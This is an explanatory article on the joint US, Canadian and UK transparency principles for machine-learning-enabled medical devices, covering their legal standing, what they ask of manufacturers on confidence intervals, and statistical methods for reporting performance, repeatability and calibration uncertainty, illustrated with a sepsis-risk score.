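# Transparency principles for machine-learning-enabled medical devices in the US, Canada and the UK, and what they ask about uncertainty

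## Who issued the principles, and what legal force do they have?

The transparency principles for machine-learning-enabled medical devices (MLMDs) are a short set of non-binding recommendations on what manufacturers should tell the people who use such devices, receive care with them or make decisions about them. Health Canada, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published them together on 13 June 2024. An MLMD uses a model learned from data to achieve its medical purpose. Every such model makes errors, and a doctor or patient who sees only the result cannot tell how far it may be off. Manufacturers can report that uncertainty in several ways, but whether they have to depends on the principles' wording and legal standing.

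Some MLMDs flag scans to help hospitals decide which ones a radiologist should read first. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) describes a2z-Omni-Triage, which checks CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for problems such as a perforated bowel or a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Other MLMDs score risk. One is the CorVista System, which RegDataLab's *QXX — Coronary Artery Disease Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* lists as cleared by the FDA on 8 September 2023. This type of device takes non-invasive measurements from the body and, according to the FDA's *Product Classification* entry, gives the presence, absence or likelihood of coronary artery disease so that a doctor can refer the patient or order further tests.

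The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The update of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries, 76 percent of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier. In October 2023 the list had just under 700 entries. The true number of authorised devices is probably higher, because the FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, and it does not present the list as comprehensive.

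### What the three regulators do

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by FDA staff, explains that most software for processing medical images falls into class II, the middle class. To sell a class II device, a manufacturer usually files a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after a section of the statute, showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. If no such device exists, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type with its own binding requirements, and later manufacturers can use the first device for comparison. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires a more demanding application.

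After a device goes on sale, the FDA collects reports of harm and malfunction, oversees recalls and issues safety warnings. Its work before sale matters more for transparency, because a reviewer can ask for missing information while the manufacturer still needs a decision. In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology AI software for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) premarket review under certain conditions. The agency refused on 1 April 2026, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. One reason was that a doctor reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. In September, the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the device centre's publications, listed a Federal Register notice on exemption from 510(k) premarket notification for the same broad group of devices.

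Health Canada sorts medical devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest risk). A manufacturer needs a Health Canada licence to sell a device in classes II to IV, and must file more evidence for higher classes. Once the device is in use, the manufacturer must report serious incidents, and Health Canada can suspend the licence or order a recall.

The MHRA has a smaller role before sale. In Great Britain, independent organisations called approved bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class, while the MHRA designates and supervises those bodies and registers the devices. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices declare for themselves that their devices meet the rules. After sale, the MHRA receives incident reports, investigates, and can restrict a device or have it withdrawn. A British manufacturer may therefore never discuss its user information with an MHRA reviewer,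 whereas an FDA reviewer will normally read an American manufacturer's proposed labelling.

### The sequence of joint documents

The three regulators began with ten principles of good machine learning practice (GMLP), published on 27 October 2021. These cover the whole life of a device, from the choice of training data to monitoring after sale. The MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) describes them as a foundation that others could build on, including standards organisations and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators.

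The regulators later based the transparency principles on two of the ten, Principles 7 and 9. Principle 7 is headed "Focus is placed on the performance of the human-AI team." Where a person works with the model's output, the regulators want developers to consider whether that person can interpret it, and to assess the person and the model together rather than the model alone. Principle 9 is headed "Users are provided clear, essential information." This information includes the intended use, the model's performance for relevant subgroups of patients, the data behind the model, acceptable inputs, known limitations and guidance on reading the interface. Users should also learn of updates and, "when available", the basis for the device's decisions.

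The regulators mention uncertainty in principle 6, on model design, but not in either of these two principles. Principle 6 lists "uncertainty/variability in the device inputs, outputs" among the things a developer should consider, and a developer could follow that advice in full without telling users anything about the uncertainty.

The second joint document, *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (MHRA, 2023), was published on 24 October 2023. It sets out five principles for plans, authorised in advance, that let a manufacturer change a device without a new application. The third was the transparency principles of June 2024. Writing for the FDA's device centre in *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Tazbaz (2024) gave their aims as international harmonisation and attention to transparency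 throughout a device's life. Each regulator hosts its own copy of the text.

The IMDRF then adopted the GMLP principles for its wider membership. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call its version, dated 27 January 2025, practically identical to the 2021 list. The headings are similar, but some of the text relevant to transparency has changed. In IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), principle 7 calls for an assessment of users' understanding of "model outputs and limitations" and of the "potential for overreliance". Principle 9 adds benefits, risks and study methodology to the list of things users should know. Users should also be told the basis of the output "to the extent possible", which is slightly stronger than the earlier "when available". Uncertainty is still covered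 under principle 6.

The FDA's GMLP page now presents this IMDRF version. In April 2026 the forum circulated a much longer draft follow-up, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, which has an appendix on labelling.

### What fed into the 2024 text

Much of the thinking behind the transparency principles goes back to a public online workshop that the FDA's device centre held in October 2021, the same month the GMLP principles came out. Shick, Webber and colleagues reported on the workshop in *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), five months before the transparency principles were published. Under the working definition that the FDA gave participants, a device is transparent to the extent that stakeholders get a clear account of its purpose, development, performance and, "when available", the logic behind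 its results. Participants broadly accepted this definition, and the regulators used almost the same wording in 2024, with "relevant audiences" in place of "stakeholders".

The groups at the workshop wanted different things:

- Patients asked for labelling written for them, including the demographics of the training data, and for a standard note in their health record when a clinician had used an AI device. They also wanted to know whether a device would inform their doctor's decision or replace it.
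- Healthcare providers wanted to be able to trust a device without an in-depth review of their own. They asked for performance figures in different populations, standard testing before authorisation, and notice of malfunctions or changes in performance.
- Payors, such as insurers, wanted assurance that a device performs well across sites and patient groups, and were uneasy about covering algorithms that go on learning after sale.
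- Industry members favoured requirements in proportion to risk and protection for proprietary information. They considered existing manuals, training and feedback channels sufficient.

Several of these requests concern how well a device performs and for whom, which is closely related to uncertainty. But Shick and colleagues don't record any group asking for confidence intervals, or for a statement of how certain an individual result is. They do note that the FDA's concept covered transparency about "a specific output or prediction" as well as about development, so the idea of providing information about a single patient's result was there from the start. The workshop also supplied the emphasis on human-centred design, which means involving users throughout development. Researchers there had recommended it as a way to fit information to each audience.

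The FDA had other channels for comment, including a public docket that it opened in 2019 and still lists as the place for feedback on the principles. Tazbaz also discussed the publication alongside two US government measures from the preceding months: President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, and a January 2024 federal rule on health information technology that covered algorithmic transparency.

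### From joint principle to statute

Joint principles carry the least legal weight. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* describes them as "considerations when adopting and advancing good transparency practices". A manufacturer that ignores them breaks no rule and faces no penalty. The IMDRF's documents have the same status. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* (Zhou and Gattinger, 2024) describes them as non-binding texts that national authorities may choose to adopt.

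The next category is **guidance**, in which a single regulator explains how it reads the law and what it would like to see in an application. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software is an example. Final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may take another approach if it satisfies the law. But FDA staff may depart from it only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement, so a manufacturer that ignores it should expect questions, which can delay its product. Carey reports that, in its April 2026 refusal, the FDA looked at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection. It found that it had put all of them on hold at some point, in each case partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or its results. This shows how much influence reviewers have before clearance, though not how often missing user information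 causes a delay.

A **recognised standard** is a technical standard, usually from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, that the FDA has accepted for use in applications. The agency revises its list of these standards regularly and published modification number 066 in August 2026. A manufacturer can declare that its device conforms to a listed standard and then file less evidence. Conformity is voluntary, and a manufacturer that doesn't use the standard must support its application by other means, but a false declaration is an offence under the statute. The regulators seem to have had this route in mind for transparency, since they end the 2024 document by looking forward to "consensus standards in this rapidly evolving field".

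**Special controls** are binding requirements that the FDA sets for one type of class II device at a time and writes into federal regulations. A recent example is the Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), an order of 17 June. It followed a De Novo request from Caption Health for software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The order requires the labelling of any device of this type to summarise its performance testing, including "results (with confidence intervals)", and to describe situations in which the device may fail. A confidence interval is a range around a measured figure, such as average error, that reflects the limited number of patients in the test.

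If a manufacturer leaves these things out, its device no longer qualifies for class II. US law automatically puts every new type of device into class III, whatever its risk, until the FDA decides otherwise, and a device of this type stays out of class III only if it complies with the special controls. If it doesn't comply, it needs premarket approval and is illegal to sell without it. Manufacturers of one group of MLMDs in the United States therefore already have a legal duty to report confidence intervals for their devices' performance. That duty predates the transparency principles, which appeared more than a year after the FDA classified the device type on 24 February 2023.

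The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the **statute** that outranks all of these. Its general controls, as the FDA calls them, apply to devices in every class and include registration, record-keeping, good manufacturing practice and a ban on misbranding. A device is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading, and the FDA reminds manufacturers of this in its clearance letters. Violations can lead to a warning letter, seizure of the product, a court injunction or prosecution. The Act contains no rule about the uncertainty of a model's output, but it treats omitting important facts as one way of misleading. A manufacturer that advertised a high accuracy figure from a very small test without disclosing the test's size could therefore, in principle, be in breach. Such a case would concern one misleading label and would be a weak basis for a general duty to report uncertainty. Change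 control plans, the subject of the 2023 joint principles, have a firmer legal basis because Congress wrote them into the Act in December 2022.

Canada and the UK have no close counterpart to special controls. Their binding requirements are in Canada's Medical Devices Regulations and the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which cover many kinds of device. Both require a device to be safe and to perform as the manufacturer intends, and both set rules for labels and instructions. Health Canada can refuse or suspend a licence if a manufacturer does not meet these requirements, and in Great Britain an approved body can withhold its certificate. Standards help manufacturers show compliance in both countries, much as in the United States. Reporting uncertainty would become compulsory in either country only if the government amended its regulations or the regulator treated such reporting as part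 of an existing duty on safety or labelling.

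## What do the principles say?

The transparency principles describe good practice and leave the choices to the manufacturer. They never use the words "must" or "should". The regulators arrange their advice under six questions: who needs information about a machine-learning-enabled medical device, why they need it, what it covers, where they find it, when they get it and how the manufacturer designs it. The FDA, MHRA and Health Canada copies differ only in spelling and minor wording.

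### Transparency, logic and explainability

The regulators define transparency as the degree to which "appropriate information" about a device, including its logic "when available", is "clearly communicated to relevant audiences". This is almost unchanged from the FDA's workshop definition. It treats transparency as a matter of degree, so it sets no threshold at which a device counts as transparent. Publishing information is not enough under this definition, because a warning buried on page 180 of a manual has not been clearly communicated.

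Logic is information about how a device reached a result, or about the basis for a decision or action. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain that logic so that a person understands it. For example, a full printout of a neural network's weights is information about how the network reached its result, but no doctor could follow it. The regulators treat logic and explainability as only parts of transparency. A manufacturer can therefore be fairly transparent about a model that nobody can explain, by describing its purpose, data and error rates well.

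The regulators also describe what makes transparency effective. Most of what they say is about delivery: the audience's needs, the choice of media and timing, and an understanding of users and their work. On content, they say that effective transparency "ensures that information that could impact risks and patient outcomes is communicated". This is the firmest statement in the document. It means people need to be told any fact that could change the risk to a patient, even if the document's later lists don't include it.

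The regulators recommend human-centred design, which they describe as an iterative process covering the whole user experience. The FDA's PDF links the term to a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Shick and colleagues cite ISO 9241-210, which covers human-centred design for interactive systems. A manufacturer working this way might show a draft results screen to nurses, note what they misread, change the screen and test it again. The regulators expect the method to help "validate transparency", which in practice means checking that people both received and understood the information.

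### Who needs information, and why

The regulators' audience for transparency includes users, who may be health professionals, caregivers or patients, such as a person with diabetes who runs a dosing app. It also includes patients when someone else uses a device in their care. For example, a person whose CT scan goes through a hospital's triage software may never see the software. The audience also includes people who make decisions about a device, such as administrators, payors and governing bodies.

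The regulators give several reasons for informing all these people. Someone who knows a device's intended use can tell whether it informs a clinician's judgement or replaces it, and the regulators treat that knowledge as a way to control risk. People who know how a device normally performs are better placed to notice errors or a decline in performance. Knowing how developers built it can help to expose bias. The regulators also expect openness, including about "known gaps in information", to foster trust and encourage adoption. This last aim may conflict with the others, because a clear account of a weak device ought to lower a buyer's confidence. The regulators don't discuss that case.

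### What they need to know

The right information depends on the device's benefits and risks and on its users' needs, so the regulators give no fixed checklist. They discuss seven kinds of information, and the wording of their recommendations varies noticeably from one kind to another.

| Information | What it covers | How the regulators recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Medical purpose and function, diseases or conditions, users, settings, target populations | "good practice"; a clear description "generally includes" these |
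| Place in the workflow | Inputs, outputs, intended effect on decisions or on a professional's judgement | "good practice" |
| Performance, benefits and risks | No particular measures | "can help one decide how best to use the device" |
| Logic | The basis of an output, or how the device reaches it | "valuable", when "available and easily understood" |
| Development | Machine learning approach, training and test data, clinical studies, later updates | "good practice" |
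| Limitations | Biases, failure modes, gaps in the data and other examples | "good practice"; this "can include" the examples |
| Upkeep | Local testing, monitoring, management of changes | "can also be helpful" |

On workflow, the regulators want the manufacturer to list the device's inputs and outputs and describe what the output is supposed to change. For example, software that sorts scans by urgency changes the order in which a radiologist reads them, while software that outlines a suspected tumour may change the diagnosis.

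The regulators cover performance in a single sentence. They name no measures, such as sensitivity (the share of sick patients that a device correctly flags), and do not repeat the request in GMLP principle 9 for performance in appropriate subgroups. They discuss differences between patient groups mainly under limitations, where a manufacturer can name the groups that its data represent poorly. A company that followed the 2024 text alone could publish one overall accuracy figure and reasonably say that it had covered performance.

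The regulators ask manufacturers to share a model's logic only when it is available and easy to understand. They think this information helps people "critically assess the device and its output" when making decisions about care. A manufacturer that chooses an opaque model has little logic to share, and the principles give it no reason to choose a different one.

The regulators give fuller advice on development. They want manufacturers to describe the data used to train the model and the data used to test its performance. A model tends to do worse on patients unlike those it learned from, so this description can help a hospital judge whether the model suits its own patients. The regulators also ask for summaries of clinical studies and for continuing updates on the model, the datasets, monitoring results and any problems found.

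For limitations, the regulators give five examples:

- biases and ways of failing that the manufacturer knows about
- "confidence intervals associated with the provided outputs"
- patient groups, or anything else, that the manufacturer knows its data cover poorly
- limits on how the manufacturer developed the model or evaluated its performance
- known circumstances in which a device's input will not match the data behind it

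Three of the five items begin with "known" in the regulators' wording. A manufacturer that tests its device on few kinds of patient will know of few failures, so it can follow this advice with a short list. Confidence intervals are the only statistical quantity the regulators name in the principles, and it is unclear whether they mean intervals for each patient's result or for the device's measured accuracy.

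The summary table at the end of the document is worded more firmly than the main text. It states that understanding a device "includes sharing relevant information on" several items, including "device limitations, including biases, confidence intervals and data characterization gaps". The table drops the main text's "can include", though it still qualifies the item on logic with "when available". Someone who reads only the table will think the regulators expect confidence intervals more definitely than the full text supports.

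Upkeep means keeping a device safe and effective for as long as people use it. The regulators suggest telling hospitals how to run their own acceptance tests, for instance by trying the software on data from past patients before relying on it. They also mention monitoring plans, "transparent reporting of successes and failures", strategies for managing changes, and ways to deal with vulnerabilities before they cause harm.

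### Where, when and how

The regulators say the information belongs in the user interface, which they define as everything the user sees, hears or touches, including packaging, labelling, alarms and training. They pay special attention to the software part, which they say can make information "personalized, adaptive and reciprocal". They don't define these words, but such an interface might, for example, show a specialist the full test results, give a patient a short explanation, and let either of them report a problem.

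The regulators' audiences include payors and many patients who never operate the device and so don't see its user interface, but the regulators don't explain where these people would find the information. Shick and colleagues reported that patients at the FDA's 2021 workshop had suggested a standard note in the health record, but the regulators did not adopt this suggestion.

A hospital may need detailed information when deciding whether to acquire a device and how to use it. Users may later need prompt notice of an update or a newly discovered problem. The regulators also suggest on-screen instructions or warnings during use, either at high-risk steps or upon "specific triggers", such as a particular feature in the input or output. A warning that appears only when a scan is blurred would fit this description. It would give the doctor information about one patient's result, but it would not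 measure how far off that result may be.

The regulators' advice on how to communicate follows from human-centred design. They advise giving each audience the right level of detail and ordering the content by importance or in whatever way best helps people decide. Plain language suits some readers, but specialised clinicians may need technical terms.

### "Interpretability, reliability, and adaptability"

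Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* that the principles emphasise "interpretability, reliability, and adaptability". In the same sentence, they name Health Canada and the MHRA as the issuers but omit the FDA. None of the three words appears anywhere in the principles, where the closest match is "adaptive".

Interpretability corresponds roughly to logic and explainability. The word also appears in GMLP principle 7, which refers to "human interpretability of the model outputs", but people use it in more than one sense. In its April 2026 draft, the IMDRF borrows a distinction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which explainability concerns the mechanisms behind a system's operation and interpretability concerns what its output means, given the system's purpose. The IMDRF then blurs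 this distinction by describing interpretability as users' ability to understand how a device arrives at its outputs. The regulators do emphasise interpretability in the sense of knowing what an output is for, in their advice on intended use and workflow. But "emphasise" is too strong for insight into the model's reasoning, which they want only when it is available and easy to understand.

Much of the information covered by the transparency principles concerns reliability, including performance, known failure modes and monitoring. The regulators recommend telling people how reliable a device is, so a manufacturer could follow these principles with a mediocre device if it was open about the device's limitations. The expectation that a device should work well comes from the GMLP principles on testing and monitoring, and from device law.

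Adaptability is the weakest of the three. "Adaptive" describes the user interface, not a model that changes after sale. The transparency principles touch on such changes in covering update notices, continuing information about the model, and strategies for managing change, but a model that never changed could still satisfy every principle.

The regulators dealt with changing models in their 2023 document on predetermined change control plans, hosted by the MHRA. A change to a model can be significant enough to need a fresh review before sale, and the regulators accepted that reviews may not keep pace with development. In a plan, the manufacturer specifies the modifications it intends to make, the protocol for making and controlling them, and an assessment of their effects. The regulators gave five principles for a good plan:

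- Focused and bounded: the plan covers specific changes, all within the device's original intended use. It includes methods for checking each change, and for stopping or reversing one that fails to meet set performance criteria.
- Risk based: the manufacturer considers the risk of each change and of all the changes together, from the first design of the plan through to use.
- Evidence based: the manufacturer gathers evidence before and after a change to show that the benefits still outweigh the risks. It justifies its measures of performance scientifically and clinically, in proportion to the risk.
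- Transparent: users and others get clear information about the device before and after a change, including the data behind the change, the testing, and the response if performance drifts.
- Total product lifecycle perspective: the manufacturer keeps considering the views of everyone concerned, and uses its existing systems for quality, monitoring and reporting throughout the device's life.

These principles restrict adaptation as much as they permit it. Their language on openness is slightly stronger, since the regulators call clear information about planned changes "the best practice", whereas in 2024 they wrote of "good practice". The principles do not mention uncertainty.

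*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a paper on evidence and monitoring for heart devices, gives a closer summary. It lists intended use, performance expectations, limitations and the role of the human user, all of which are in the text of the principles, but it leaves out logic. The difference matters because Lechuga López and colleagues use their three words to connect the principles to uncertainty quantification (UQ). After noting that health AI regulations rarely mention UQ explicitly, they call the three qualities "core principles underlying the objectives of UQ". The regulators do name a specific method, confidence intervals, which would have given the survey a more direct connection than shared aims.

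### An example: a sepsis-risk score

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Suppose a company sells software that uses vital signs and blood tests to score adults in an emergency department from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis within the next 24 hours. If the company followed the principles closely, it would work through the six questions roughly as follows.

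- Who: doctors and nurses get the score with instructions for reading it. Patients and families get a short notice that software helped to assess them. The hospital's managers and insurers get the full test results.
- Why: a score that is too low can delay treatment, and one that is too high can lead to treatment the patient doesn't need. The company therefore puts the facts about both errors ahead of its account of the algorithm.
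- What:
  - Intended use: adults with a suspected infection, and not children or patients already in intensive care.
  - Workflow: which tests the software needs, and a statement that clinicians should weigh the score with their other findings.
  - Performance: how many sepsis cases the score catches and how many false alarms it raises, overall and by age, sex and ethnicity.
  - Logic: which measurements pushed this patient's score up or down.
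  - Development: the type of model, the number of patients and hospitals in the data, and how physicians decided which patients really had sepsis.
  - Limitations: groups with few patients in the data, known failures, and confidence intervals.
  - Upkeep: how the hospital can test the score on its own patients, and how the company monitors it.
- Where: the most important points appear beside the score, with a link to the rest. The notice for patients goes somewhere they will see it, such as the discharge papers.
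- When: the hospital receives the test results before it buys. Clinicians see a warning when a blood test is missing, and hear about any update before it takes effect.
- How: the company tries out the screen with emergency staff under time pressure and revises it until they read it correctly.

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, shows how much of this is feasible. The FDA (2024) put it into class II on 2 April 2024, about ten weeks before the principles came out. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the agency's decision summary. The software uses up to 22 measurements to sort patients into four risk categories. Prenosis trained it on 2,366 patients and validated it on 746 others at three independent hospital sites. The summary warns that a score of 20 does not mean a 20 percent chance of sepsis, as many users would otherwise assume. It also explains that the developers set the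 border between low and medium risk to catch as many cases as they could while accepting a false-positive rate of 50 percent, and a doctor who knows that will read "medium" with more caution.

For this type of device, US law already requires several of the disclosures in the example. Under the special controls in the FDA's order, the labelling must summarise the development and validation data, give the validation results, and identify groups and situations for which the device may not perform as expected. The screen must show each score with the information users need to interpret it, and the manufacturer must have procedures for telling users how well the device currently performs. But the order does not require an explanation of how the software reached a particular score, and it does not mention confidence intervals.

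Prenosis shows the reasons for a score anyway. On the sample screen that Innolitics reproduces, the patient has a score of 92, in the "very high" category. The screen lists the measurements that raised the score, including a breathing rate of 63 and a systolic blood pressure of 77, and those that lowered it. It also shows that a value for albumin, a blood protein, was unavailable. The software replaces such missing values with estimates based on its training data. The screen shows no range around the score.

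## What kinds of uncertainty can a device report?

Prenosis could add a range to its sepsis score to reflect ordinary variation in the patient's blood tests, or the small number of similar patients in the training data. It could instead publish a range around the software's accuracy across all patients. These ranges need different data and calculations, and a doctor who mistakes one for another may trust a result too much or too little.

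### Performance uncertainty

Performance uncertainty is uncertainty about a device's measured accuracy across patients. It arises because a different sample of test patients would have given a somewhat different figure. Manufacturers usually express it as a confidence interval.

Take a device that looks for a disease on scans. If it flags X of the n diseased patients in a test, its measured sensitivity is p = X/n. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, has these two ends:

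[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ]

The number z sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95 percent. If the device flags 90 of 100 diseased patients, its sensitivity is 90 percent. The centre of the interval is 0.885 and each end lies 0.060 away, so the interval runs from about 83 to 94 percent. If the device flags nine of ten diseased patients over 80 years old in another test, its sensitivity is again 90 percent, but the interval runs from about 60 to 98 percent. If the manufacturer publishes only the two sensitivities, the device looks equally good in both groups, although the data don't rule out that it misses four in ten of the older patients.

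A simpler textbook formula, the Wald interval, is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). For nine patients out of ten, it gives an upper end of 109 percent, which is impossible. For ten out of ten, it gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that ten patients are enough to prove the device perfect. The Wilson interval for ten out of ten is about 72 to 100 percent.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how well such methods work. They used the results of 19 models on 12 medical image classification tasks to simulate thousands of test sets of various sizes, then counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. With ten cases, the Wilson interval contained it close to 95 percent of the time. The figure was 91 percent for the most common version of the bootstrap, which resamples the test cases many times and measures the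 spread of the results. The difference mattered only below about 25 cases. With ten cases, however, even a reliable interval was about 50 percentage points wide. A manufacturer would typically need around 250 cases to narrow it to 10 points.

The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many patients. Only patients with the disease count when estimating sensitivity. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about the relevant cases for text classifiers. If 2 percent of patients have the disease, a manufacturer must test about 5,000 people to find 100 who have it.

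The "95 percent" means that if researchers repeated the whole test many times, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true sensitivity. This assumes that the test patients are a random sample of the people who will use the device. If a manufacturer tests only at two university hospitals, the interval does not account for worse results at a rural clinic. It also does not show how uncertain the result is for a particular patient, since the range of 83 to 94 percent is the same for a clear scan and an ambiguous one. André and colleagues call uncertainty about individual predictions "a fundamentally different notion".

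### Repeatability and reproducibility

Many devices measure something, such as the width of an artery, and a doctor needs to know how much the number would change if the measurement were repeated. *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers* (Ye, Lim and Huang, 2022) defines **repeatability** as the precision of measurements under identical conditions, and **reproducibility** as their precision under different conditions, such as another scanner or hospital. In the paper's model, each measurement is the sum of the person's true value, an error that changes with every repeat, an error due to the conditions, and a term for conditions that affect some people more than others.

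To estimate repeatability, researchers usually scan each person twice within a short time. Half the squared difference between the two results is the variance for that person. The square root of the average variance across people is the within-subject standard deviation. Multiplying this by 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, gives the repeatability coefficient. If nothing about a patient has changed, two measurements should differ by less than this coefficient about 95 percent of the time.

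In *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans*, Bunk, Bruins Slot and colleagues (2026) applied chest CT software from Siemens Healthineers to pairs of scans from 1,436 people, taken 85 days apart on average. The within-subject standard deviation for the widest point of the ascending aorta, the artery that leaves the heart, was 0.9 mm, and the repeatability coefficient was 2.5 mm. A doctor who sees this measurement rise from 43 to 45 mm can't be sure that the aorta has grown, because the change is smaller than the repeatability coefficient.

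For calcium in the coronary arteries, the repeatability coefficient was 337 mm³. That is wider than the study's "moderate" category, which runs from 100 to 300 mm³, and about 27 percent of people changed category between scans. Yet Bunk and colleagues rate the agreement as excellent, because the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.93. The ICC is the share of the variation in measurements that comes from real differences between people. Calcium varied so much between these people that even a large measurement error made up a small share of the variation. A doctor following one patient over time would learn more from the repeatability coefficient than from the ICC.

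These figures may make repeatability look better than it is in routine use, because the researchers removed measurements with visible errors before the analysis and some of the researchers work for Siemens Healthineers. They may also make it look worse, because some patients may really have changed in the months between scans. The study is almost entirely about repeatability, since each person had both scans on the same scanner.

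Repeating the calculation on one image is a much weaker test, because a conventional neural network gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental AI, calls this "deterministic repeatability" and found no study that had taken a second X-ray or compared institutions. General-purpose models that generate text can give different answers even for the same image. In *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography*, one such model estimated the amount of fluid around the lungs from X-rays, with an ICC of 0.99 within a session but 0.88 between sessions.

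Good repeatability does not make a measurement accurate. A device that always reads 3 mm too high repeats perfectly.

### A probability for each patient

Other devices give the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. A user can take such a number at face value only if the device is calibrated, meaning that for every stated probability p:

P(disease | stated probability = p) = p

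Of the patients to whom a calibrated device assigns a 30 percent probability of disease, 30 percent have the disease. The Sepsis ImmunoScore's scores are not calibrated probabilities.

A **reliability diagram** is the usual way to check calibration. Researchers group patients by stated probability, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent. They plot each group's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its patients who had the disease on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated device lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the device overstates the risk.

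The **expected calibration error** (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between the stated and observed figures, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

ECE = Σ (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |observed share − average stated probability|

Suppose a device estimates a 5 percent risk of disease for 800 patients, and 40 of them (5 percent) have it. For another 200 patients it estimates a 60 percent risk, but 80 of them (40 percent) have the disease. The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, even though the device overstates the risk by 20 percentage points for the patients whom doctors are most likely to treat.

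A device can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Device A reports a 10 percent risk for every patient. Its reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal, and its ECE is zero. Device B reports a 2 percent risk for 800 patients, of whom 16 have the disease, and a 42 percent risk for the other 200, of whom 84 have it. Device B is also perfectly calibrated, but unlike device A, it helps a doctor decide whom to test further. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends measuring calibration together with accuracy.

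The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. Lower is better, and device A scores 0.090 against 0.064 for device B. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is also useful alongside the ECE. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Device A has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than random guessing, and device B has 0.86.

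A device's calibration depends on the population it is used in. If device A were used in a clinic where 20 percent of patients had the disease, its 10 percent estimate would be too low for the group as a whole. Even in the original population, 10 percent might be an average of a 5 percent risk for younger patients and a 15 percent risk for older ones.

When the result is a measurement, the counterpart of a probability is a **prediction interval**, a range that should contain the patient's true value at a stated rate. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, discuss the classic version for linear regression with one input, x:

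ŷ ± t · s · √( 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / ((n − 1) · sₓ²) )

Here ŷ is the predicted value, s is the typical size of the model's errors, n is the number of training patients, and t replaces the z used above. The values x̄ and sₓ are the average and standard deviation of the input in the training data. The interval is wider for patients far from the average. More training data narrows it, but only up to a point, because the 1 under the root represents variation between individual patients, which more data doesn't reduce. The formula relies on assumptions that complex models violate, so manufacturers need other methods for those models. Writers also use the terms loosely. Bhatt and colleagues, for instance, call the error bars around a single prediction "confidence intervals".

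### Noisy data and gaps in the model's knowledge

A device might give two patients a 50 percent chance of disease for different reasons. The model may have been trained on thousands of people similar to the first patient, half of whom had the disease, but on nobody similar to the second. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty **aleatoric**, which comes from noise or overlap in the data, and the second **epistemic**, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Training on more patients would reduce only the epistemic part, so a hospital needs better information about the patient, such as a more reliable test, to reduce the aleatoric part.

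*Decoding uncertainty for clinical decision-making* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Pederzanil and Laviola, 2025) gives medical examples of uncertainty from the data and from the model. Data are uncertain because, for example, a patient's blood pressure changes during the day and a scale has limited precision. A model can add uncertainty if it ignores the genetics of a disease or if developers built it for one age range. The boundary between the two kinds is not always clear. The paper classes incomplete medical records as aleatoric, yet a hospital could often reduce that uncertainty by finding the missing pages.

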